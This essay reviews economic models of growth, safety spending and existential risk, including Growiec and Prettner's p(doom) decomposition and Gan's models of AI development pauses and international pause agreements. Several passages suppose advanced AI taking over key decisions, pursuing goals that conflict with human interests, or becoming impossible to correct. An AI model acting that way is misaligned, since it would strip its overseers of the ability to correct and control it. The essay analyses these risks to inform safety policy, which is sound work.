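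Newer estimates of d are scarce. In Righetti's scenario for GovAI, AI adds 12,000 expected deaths a year, which is 0.00015% of humanity and about a fourteenth of the superforecasters' d. The scenario covers only attacks by individuals and very small groups, so it probably leaves out most of the extinction risk. But it suggests that AI's help to these attackers would not by itself bring d close to the break-even point.

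### Newer benefit-cost studies

Most recent studies estimate the value of reducing catastrophic risk but leave out the benefits of the technologies that cause it. *Economic Analysis of Global Catastrophic Risks Under Uncertainty* (2025), from National Chung-Hsing University in Taiwan, estimates the value of halving all such risks over the next century, except purely natural ones. Its main calculation uses no discounting and counts effects on a scale of a million years. The estimated benefits of this reduction are substantial across a wide range of assumed risks and shrink as the discount rate rises. This supports spending on safety, but it cannot show whether a technology's benefits outweigh its dangers.

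The same study describes work closer to ordinary government accounting. Shulman and Thornley (2025) defend standard cost-benefit analysis and conclude that governments should spend much more on reducing catastrophic risks. Graham and colleagues (2025) estimate the cost to Australia of pandemic risk at about $4.45 billion and of nuclear war at about $3.58 billion.

Clancy's newer estimate, in *A little progress is worth a trillion dollars* (2026), leaves out technological risk. He estimates the value of speeding up American technological progress by 5% for one year. Each American would gain about $90 a year for 25 years and 1.8 days of life, worth $765 billion and $479 billion respectively across the population. Risk can be added to this calculation using his value of $282,000 for a year of life. The average American has about 40 years left, so each death would cost about $11 million, and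 about 110,000 extra deaths, or one American in 3,000, would cancel the gain.

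## Economic models of growth, safety and extinction risk

Clancy sets the yearly danger in advance, regardless of how rich people become or how much they spend on safety. Some economists instead model growth and catastrophe together and let safety spending respond to wealth. In several of these models, faster technological progress can make the world more dangerous for decades and still lower the chance that a catastrophe ever happens.

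### Why richer societies buy more safety

Jones (2016), in *Life and Growth*, studied how an economy should grow when some new technologies save lives and others threaten them. The 2013 draft of Jones's *Life and Growth* opens with a model that works like Russian roulette. Each round of research raises consumption by a fraction g, but with a small probability π it kills the people who would have enjoyed it. The research is worth doing as long as

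g > [π / (1 − π)] × u(c) / (u′(c) × c)

Here u(c) is the wellbeing people get from consumption c, and u′(c) is the extra wellbeing per unit of additional consumption. The last fraction is the value of a period of life, in multiples of what people consume in that period. How this value changes depends on γ, which measures how quickly the wellbeing from extra consumption falls as people consume more. If γ is 2, doubling someone's consumption cuts the wellbeing they get from an extra dollar to a quarter of what it was.

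When γ is 1 or more, life becomes more valuable relative to consumption as people grow richer, so the gamble eventually stops being worth taking. As an invented example, suppose γ is 2, each round of research raises consumption by 2% but carries a 0.1% chance of disaster, and a period of life is now worth four times what people consume in it. Society should then stop doing research once it is about four times as rich as today.

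In a fuller model, Jones adds research that saves lives. Workers and scientists shift steadily towards it if γ is greater than 1 + β, where β is the percentage fall in the death rate from spending 1% more on safety. The people in this model care only about themselves, not later generations, and buy more safety only because they have more to lose.

There is decent evidence that this happens with ordinary deaths. The share of US research money that goes to health rose from about 7% in 1960 to about 25% in 2007. Estimates of β for health spending run from 0.10 to 0.29, so a γ of about 1.3 is enough. Many studies of work and investment find a higher γ, though some find one below 1. But while a person who buys a safer car gets most of the benefit, protection against extinction helps everybody, including those who refuse to pay for it, so countries may spend far too little on it even when they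 are rich.

### Aschenbrenner's hazard function

Aschenbrenner (2020), in *Existential risk and growth*, applied this approach to catastrophes that could end civilisation. The hazard rate in the model is

δ = δ̄ × C^ε × H^(−β)

where C is the world's total consumption, H is its total output of safety goods, such as laboratory protection, and δ̄ is a constant that sets the overall level. A larger ε means that consumption adds more danger, and a larger β means that safety goods remove more.

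If the world doubles both consumption and safety, the hazard rate is multiplied by 2^(ε − β). An early draft of *Existential Risk and Growth* (Aschenbrenner, 2019) uses ε = 0.4 and β = 0.3 in a simulation. With those values, doubling consumption and safety raises the hazard rate by 7%. To keep the rate constant while consumption doubles, the world needs about 2.5 times as much safety.

| | Safety's share of the economy stays fixed | Safety's share rises with wealth (γ above 1) |
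|---|---|---|
| ε below β | Hazard falls to zero | Hazard falls to zero |
| ε somewhat above β | Hazard grows without limit | Hazard rises, then falls to zero |
| ε far above β | Hazard grows without limit | Catastrophe is certain eventually |

Aschenbrenner thinks the middle row is the most likely, and calls its rise and fall in risk an existential risk Kuznets curve, after a similar curve that economists use for pollution. His reason is that risk has grown over the past century even though the share of output spent on safety has probably risen too. The support for this is thin, because the draft has no good data on safety spending and part of its case that risk has grown is a passage about the Doomsday Clock. Aschenbrenner also finds the bottom row, where no policy could prevent an eventual catastrophe, "surprisingly possible".

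In the draft's simulation, today's hazard rate is 0.1% a year and humanity has a 19.3% chance of long-term survival. Raising population growth from 1% to 2% a year for thirty years speeds up the economy and raises that chance to 20.8%. An observer during the faster growth, or even a few centuries later, would see only an increase in the hazard rate. Faster growth helps in this model only if it brings forward a lasting increase in wealth. A temporary boom that leaves the economy no larger in the long run lowers the chance of survival by 0.17 percentage points.

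### How faster growth can lower cumulative risk

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, show that the main argument can be made with very little economics. If X is the hazard rate added up over all future years, the chance of surviving is e^(−X), which rises as X falls.

Now add up the same risk by level of technology instead of by year. The risk the world takes on at level A is the hazard rate there, δ(A), multiplied by the time it spends there. That time is 1 divided by the speed at which technology advances, dA/dt. Over all levels, this gives

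X = ∫ δ(A) / (dA/dt) dA

If technology passes through a level twice as fast, the world takes on half as much risk at that level. The next level may be more dangerous, but the world would have had to pass through it anyway.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that technology goes through three stages with hazard rates of 0.1%, 0.3% and 0.1% a year, and that the danger then ends. Each stage lasts 50 years with slow growth and 25 years with fast growth.

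| | Slow growth | Fast growth |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard rate in year 30 | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| Cumulative risk after 50 years | 4.9% | 9.5% |
| After 75 years | 11.8% | 11.8% |
| After 150 years | 22.1% | 11.8% |

After 50 years, fast growth has led to twice as much cumulative risk as slow growth. But the fast-growing world then has only one stage left to get through, at a low hazard rate, while the slow-growing world is just entering the most dangerous stage.

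This result holds only if the danger eventually ends. If the hazard rate never falls towards zero, a catastrophe is certain at any speed, and faster growth may only bring it sooner. The result also requires everything that makes the world safer to speed up as much as everything that makes it more dangerous. Clancy assumes that extra science brings forward the start of the dangerous period but not its end, so speed counts as a harm in his model.

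Stopping growth does not eliminate extinction risk if some danger already exists. Even at a constant hazard rate of 0.1% a year, the probability of extinction reaches 63% over a thousand years and approaches 100% over longer periods.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner then add a policymaker who chooses how much consumption to give up for safety:

δ = δ̄ × A^α × x^β

Here x is the share of possible consumption that people actually enjoy. A strict rule on a dangerous technology lowers x. At first the policymaker gives up nothing, and the hazard rate rises with technology. Once people are rich enough, safety becomes worth more than further consumption. In the long run the hazard rate then falls each year by

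[(β − α)(γ − 1) / (β + γ − 1)] × g

where g is the growth rate of technology. Survival is possible only if γ is above 1, because otherwise the hazard rate falls too slowly or not at all.

In their illustration, α is 1, β is 2, γ is 1.5 and technology grows by 2% a year. The hazard rate is 0.1% a year today and starts to fall in about 25 years. In the long run it falls by only 0.4% a year, so it would take about 170 years to halve. Humanity's chance of survival is about 65%, and skipping ahead ten years of progress raises it by 0.7 percentage points. The gain is small because a decade at today's hazard rate carries only about a 1% risk.

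### What regulatory lag does to the result

The policymaker in this model responds immediately and chooses the best available policy. In practice, rules come late. To see how much that matters in the three-stage example, suppose that rules cause both falls in the hazard rate, from 0.3% to 0.1% and then to zero.

| When the rules take effect | Slow growth | Fast growth |
|---|---|---|
| As soon as each stage ends | 22.1% | 11.8% |
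| The 0.3% stage lasts 20 years longer on both paths | 26.7% | 16.9% |
| On fixed dates, in years 100 and 150 | 22.1% | 25.9% |
| Never (risk over the first 150 years) | 29.5% | 33.0% |
| Never (risk in the long run) | 100% | 100% |

If regulation lags by the same amount of time on the faster and slower growth paths, the lag increases risk on both, but faster growth still lowers cumulative risk. If the rules instead take effect on fixed dates, faster growth raises cumulative risk, because the dangerous technology arrives 25 years sooner but the rules don't take effect any earlier.

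In this example, fast growth increases cumulative risk if it lengthens the most dangerous stage by more than about 42 years. This break-even point is lower when the stages are shorter. If each stage lasted 5 years with slow growth and 2.5 with fast growth, an extra lag of about four years would be enough to increase cumulative risk. The EU took more than five years to get from first proposing the AI Act to enforcing its rules on general-purpose models.

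Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a starker example of rules that follow a fixed schedule. Safety improves so that the hazard rate at a given level of technology falls as 1/(1 + t)², where t is time, while technology grows as (1 + t)^k. If k is 0.5, X is 2 and the chance of survival is 13.5%. If k is 1.5, the hazard rate still falls every year, but so slowly that X grows without limit and a catastrophe is certain.

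The record on AI and biotechnology is mixed, but I think it is closer to the table's row for fixed dates than to the one for immediate response. European legislators added rules for general-purpose models once ChatGPT appeared, so they were responding at least partly to the technology. But DNA screening is still mostly voluntary after years of warnings, even in rich countries.

Wealth may also do little for safety when countries are rivals. In a forum discussion of the first draft, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, the researcher Carl Shulman objected that fear of being conquered can drive spending on dangerous technology however rich people are. This fits China's experience, since it has built up its nuclear arsenal while growing much richer. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, likewise find that the risk from advanced AI depends on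 market structure and institutions as well as on the technology.

According to a forum *Summary* of his paper, Thorstad has a different objection to the 2020 model: it ties risk to consumption, when the growth of technology is a likelier source of the most worrying dangers. The 2024 model resolves this by making the hazard rate depend directly on technology, but it doesn't resolve Shulman's objection because it still has a single policymaker.

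Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that bad policy could reverse their result, but think the failure would have to be severe and lasting. They also stress that they are not arguing against regulation. In their model, growth makes the world safer largely by bringing strict rules sooner. In *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk*, Clancy draws a more cautious lesson from such models, which is that richer societies should give safety more weight relative to growth.

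### When the danger comes from the change itself

So far the model has covered state risk, where the hazard rate depends on which technologies exist. Transition risk comes from introducing them. Trammell and Aschenbrenner represent transition risk by multiplying the hazard rate by the speed of progress raised to a power, ζ. Faster progress still means less time at each technology level, so the total risk incurred at a level is proportional to speed^(ζ − 1).

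If ζ is 1, the speed of technological development doesn't affect total risk, because each new technology adds the same risk however soon it arrives. If ζ is 0.5, doubling the speed cuts total risk by 29%. If ζ is 1.5, doubling the speed raises it by 41%, perhaps because people who run many dangerous experiments at once make more mistakes.

A good policy response strengthens the case for acceleration here too. Once the policymaker has begun to restrict consumption for safety, a brief acceleration lowers total risk as long as ζ is below 1 + β/(γ − 1), which is 5 with the values in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's illustration. But this assumes that one safety measure can cover many experiments at the same cost. Testing sewage for new diseases works like that, but protective equipment doesn't, because every laboratory needs its own. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that other plausible models would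 probably not give this result.

Most technologies bring both kinds of risk, so the best speed depends on the mix. The next table uses invented numbers and sets ζ to 2. At today's speed, one kind of risk contributes 0.20 to X and the other 0.05.

| Speed of progress | Cumulative risk, mostly state | Cumulative risk, mostly transition |
|---|---|---|
| Half of today's | 34.6% | 18.1% |
| Today's | 22.1% | 22.1% |
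| Double | 18.1% | 34.6% |
| Four times | 22.1% | 55.6% |

The same model could therefore lead someone who worries mainly about existing nuclear arsenals to want faster progress, and someone who worries about the creation of more powerful AI to want slower progress. Ord estimates that AI is a hundred times as dangerous as nuclear war, which points towards the right-hand column if most of the danger from AI lies in creating it.

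Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in a revised *Existential Risk and Growth*, conclude that the safest growth rate is typically above zero and may easily be high. According to a passage of the paper reproduced in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), this rate can have an upper limit if the hazard rises more than proportionally with the pace of experiments. But the safest rate is never zero as long as any state risk exists.

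These formulas leave out preparation that takes time rather than money. If researchers need ten years to learn how to control a technology, a richer world that has had only five may still not know how.

### How much AI risk is worth taking

Models of AI risk also depend on γ. In *The Economics of p(doom)* (2026, first circulated in March 2025), Growiec and Prettner ask how much extinction risk a government acting for all of humanity should accept in return for the growth that AI could bring. They consider AI that can do every economically valuable task better than people.

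They split the chance of disaster into four parts: such AI arrives (p1), it takes over the main decisions (p2), its goals conflict with human interests (p3), or its goals are good at first but nobody can correct them later (p4). Together these give

p(doom) = p1 × p2 × p3 + p1 × p2 × (1 − p3) × p4

If every part is 50%, the total is 19%. No one has surveyed experts on the separate parts, so Growiec and Prettner use their own illustrative values. They don't try to predict the total.

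They test four values of γ, which measures both aversion to risk and how quickly the value of extra consumption falls. A simplified one-off gamble shows why the choice of γ matters. In it, people now consume ten times the minimum they need to survive, and AI would either multiply their consumption by 100 or kill everyone immediately.

| γ | Largest extinction risk worth taking |
|---|---|
| 0.7 | 86% |
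| 1 | 67% |
| 1.5 | 29% |
| 2 | 10% |

When γ is above 1, wellbeing has a ceiling, and people who are already fairly well off cannot gain much from even unlimited wealth. When γ is 1 or less there is no ceiling, so a large enough gain can justify almost any gamble. (The actual model spreads gains and risks over time and discounts the future, so its thresholds differ.)

Growiec and Prettner prefer values above 1. With those values, they find that the government should spend a great deal to reduce the risk, and that it may do better to give up such AI entirely if the risk cannot be brought to zero. The second conclusion reverses only if wellbeing is unbounded, and even then the government should spend heavily on safety.

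A γ above 1 therefore makes survival possible in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, because people come to prefer safety as they grow rich. It also means that a dangerous leap in wealth is not worth the risk, so someone can consistently favour ordinary growth and oppose a gamble on AI.

The weak point is the estimate of γ, which researchers derive from how people save, work and invest. Growiec and Prettner concede that nobody knows whether γ also describes how much extinction risk humanity would accept. They add that a few politicians and company heads will probably make the decision, and that these people may be unusually willing to take risks.

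### When a pause in AI development lowers risk

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models the preparation time that the growth models leave out. The model covers the period from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top experts at virtually all mental work. The catastrophe is a permanent loss of human control, and its monthly hazard rate is

λ = [h(F) + k(F) × speed] × e^(−S)

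F is the capability of the best AI, h(F) is the state risk of running it, and k(F) is the transition risk for each step up in capability. S is the stock of safety knowledge, and the hazard rate halves each time S rises by 0.69.

Without safety research, slowing down adds months of state risk and leaves the transition risk unchanged, since the steps are the same. A slower pace helps if researchers use the extra months to learn something that makes every later step safer.

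Gan takes the main numbers from the AI Futures Project, a group that publishes AI forecasts and policy proposals. At full speed, the period lasts 18 months and carries a 75% risk of catastrophe, which corresponds to an X of 1.386. A 12-month pause at the beginning, with ordinary safety research, cuts the later hazard by 64%, to 0.493. Running the existing AI for an extra year adds 0.018, bringing the total to 0.511, which corresponds to a 40% risk of catastrophe.

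The 40% figure is not evidence that a pause would work, because Gan chose the productivity of safety research so that the pause would match the AI Futures Project's guess that strict safety rules would reduce the risk to about 40%. The comparison between early and late pauses is more informative. A short pause lowers risk if a month of research removes more later hazard than a month of waiting adds. With Gan's values, and assuming that development resumes at its old speed, the two hazards are as follows.

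| When the pause begins | Hazard from waiting, per month | Later hazard removed, per month |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.002 | 0.119 |
| Month 15, halfway up the capability scale | 0.053 | 0.090 |
| Month 18, just before the end | 0.60 | 0 |

An early pause would lower risk even if safety research were a tenth as productive as the model assumes. From about month 16, a pause with ordinary safety research raises risk, because the AI is already dangerous to run and little development remains for the pause to make safer. If companies give all their computing power to customers during the pause, safety knowledge grows at half its usual rate, and a pause in month 15 raises risk instead of lowering it.

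This pattern depends on assuming that the first AI in the period is fairly safe and that three-quarters of the danger comes in the last three months. The model also leaves out any danger after AI reaches the top of the scale. If the danger continued after that, late research would have more to protect against, and late pauses would look better.

The 75% figure matters less for the decision whether to pause. It is far higher than most estimates, including those of the experts in the 2022 tournament. If the risk at full speed were 5% and every hazard shrank in proportion, the same 12-month pause would still help, reducing the risk to 1.9%, but the gain would be much smaller.

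Gan also asks whether a regulator could promise both a ceiling on monthly risk and a delay of no more than a year. At the end of the period, AI without safeguards is 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows, so safety research has to halve the hazard nearly six times. If all computing power goes to safety, each halving takes 2.9 months, for a total of 17.2 months. The regulator has 30 months, so it could not keep the promise if research were less than 57% as productive as assumed.

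A simple plan succeeds if productivity is at least 69% of the assumed level. The company spends a year on safety research alone, then develops AI along the original path a year late. Computing power quadruples in that year, so development needs an eighth of the total instead of half, and the rest can go to more safety research. At 69% of the assumed productivity, the risk of catastrophe is 8%. Customers lose 13% of the value they would have received over five years, and everything they would have received in the first two years.

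### Pausing with a rival

A pause that makes one country safer can make the world less safe. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) adds to its model a rival that is six months behind the leader and keeps racing. The rival makes much of its progress by copying the leader, so it would need 12 months to catch up if the leader stopped. Some rules that slow the leader late in development, such as a monthly risk ceiling, lower the leader's risk but raise global risk, because they give the rival time to catch up when AI is already very capable. Rules that spread the delay over the whole period avoid this.

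If both countries pause, each needs time to detect and respond to secret development by the other. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so the longer the agreement lasts, the faster a country that cheats can catch up. The time it would need falls from 12 months to 5.7 after two years. In Gan's example, both sides benefit from keeping the agreement for 18.9 months. Joint safety research that each side can verify extends that to 25.5 months, and halving the cost of monitoring extends it to 31.8. If monitoring costs twice as much, the agreement fails from the start.

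The AI Futures Project has proposed a five-year pause between the United States and China, which is far longer than any of these. It would need cheaper monitoring or faster responses than the example assumes. This is an unusual kind of regulatory lag, because the rule is introduced on time but advances in technology gradually make it ineffective.

### What researchers have measured

| Quantity | Where the value comes from |
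|---|---|
| γ | Studies of saving, work and investment, mostly above 1 |
| Effect of safety spending on ordinary deaths | US death rates and health spending, 0.10 to 0.29 |
| Long-run returns to research | Estimates for the whole economy, 0.5 to 2 |
| Effect of technology and safety spending on extinction risk (α, β, ε, ζ) | Assumed |
| Today's hazard rate of 0.1% a year | Assumed, following a figure in Stern's 2007 climate review |
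| Computing power doubles every six months | Past trend in AI training, assumed to continue |
| 18 months and 75% risk at full speed | Judgements by the AI Futures Project |
| Equal shares of state and transition risk from AI | Assumed |
| Productivity of AI safety research | Chosen to produce the 40% risk after a pause |

The measured quantities describe ordinary economic life, but whether speed helps depends largely on the assumed ones. Better data on consumption would not settle the value of ζ, for example, because there have been too few technological catastrophes to tell whether hurried experiments are more dangerous than slow ones.

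The productivity of AI safety research may be easier to study, because researchers can test whether a new method catches more misbehaviour in existing models. They would still have to estimate how much each improvement lowers the chance of losing control of a much more capable model. Gan notes that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, thinks better models have greatly raised the productivity of safety research in recent years, but nobody has yet quantified the claimed increase in a way that a regulator could use.
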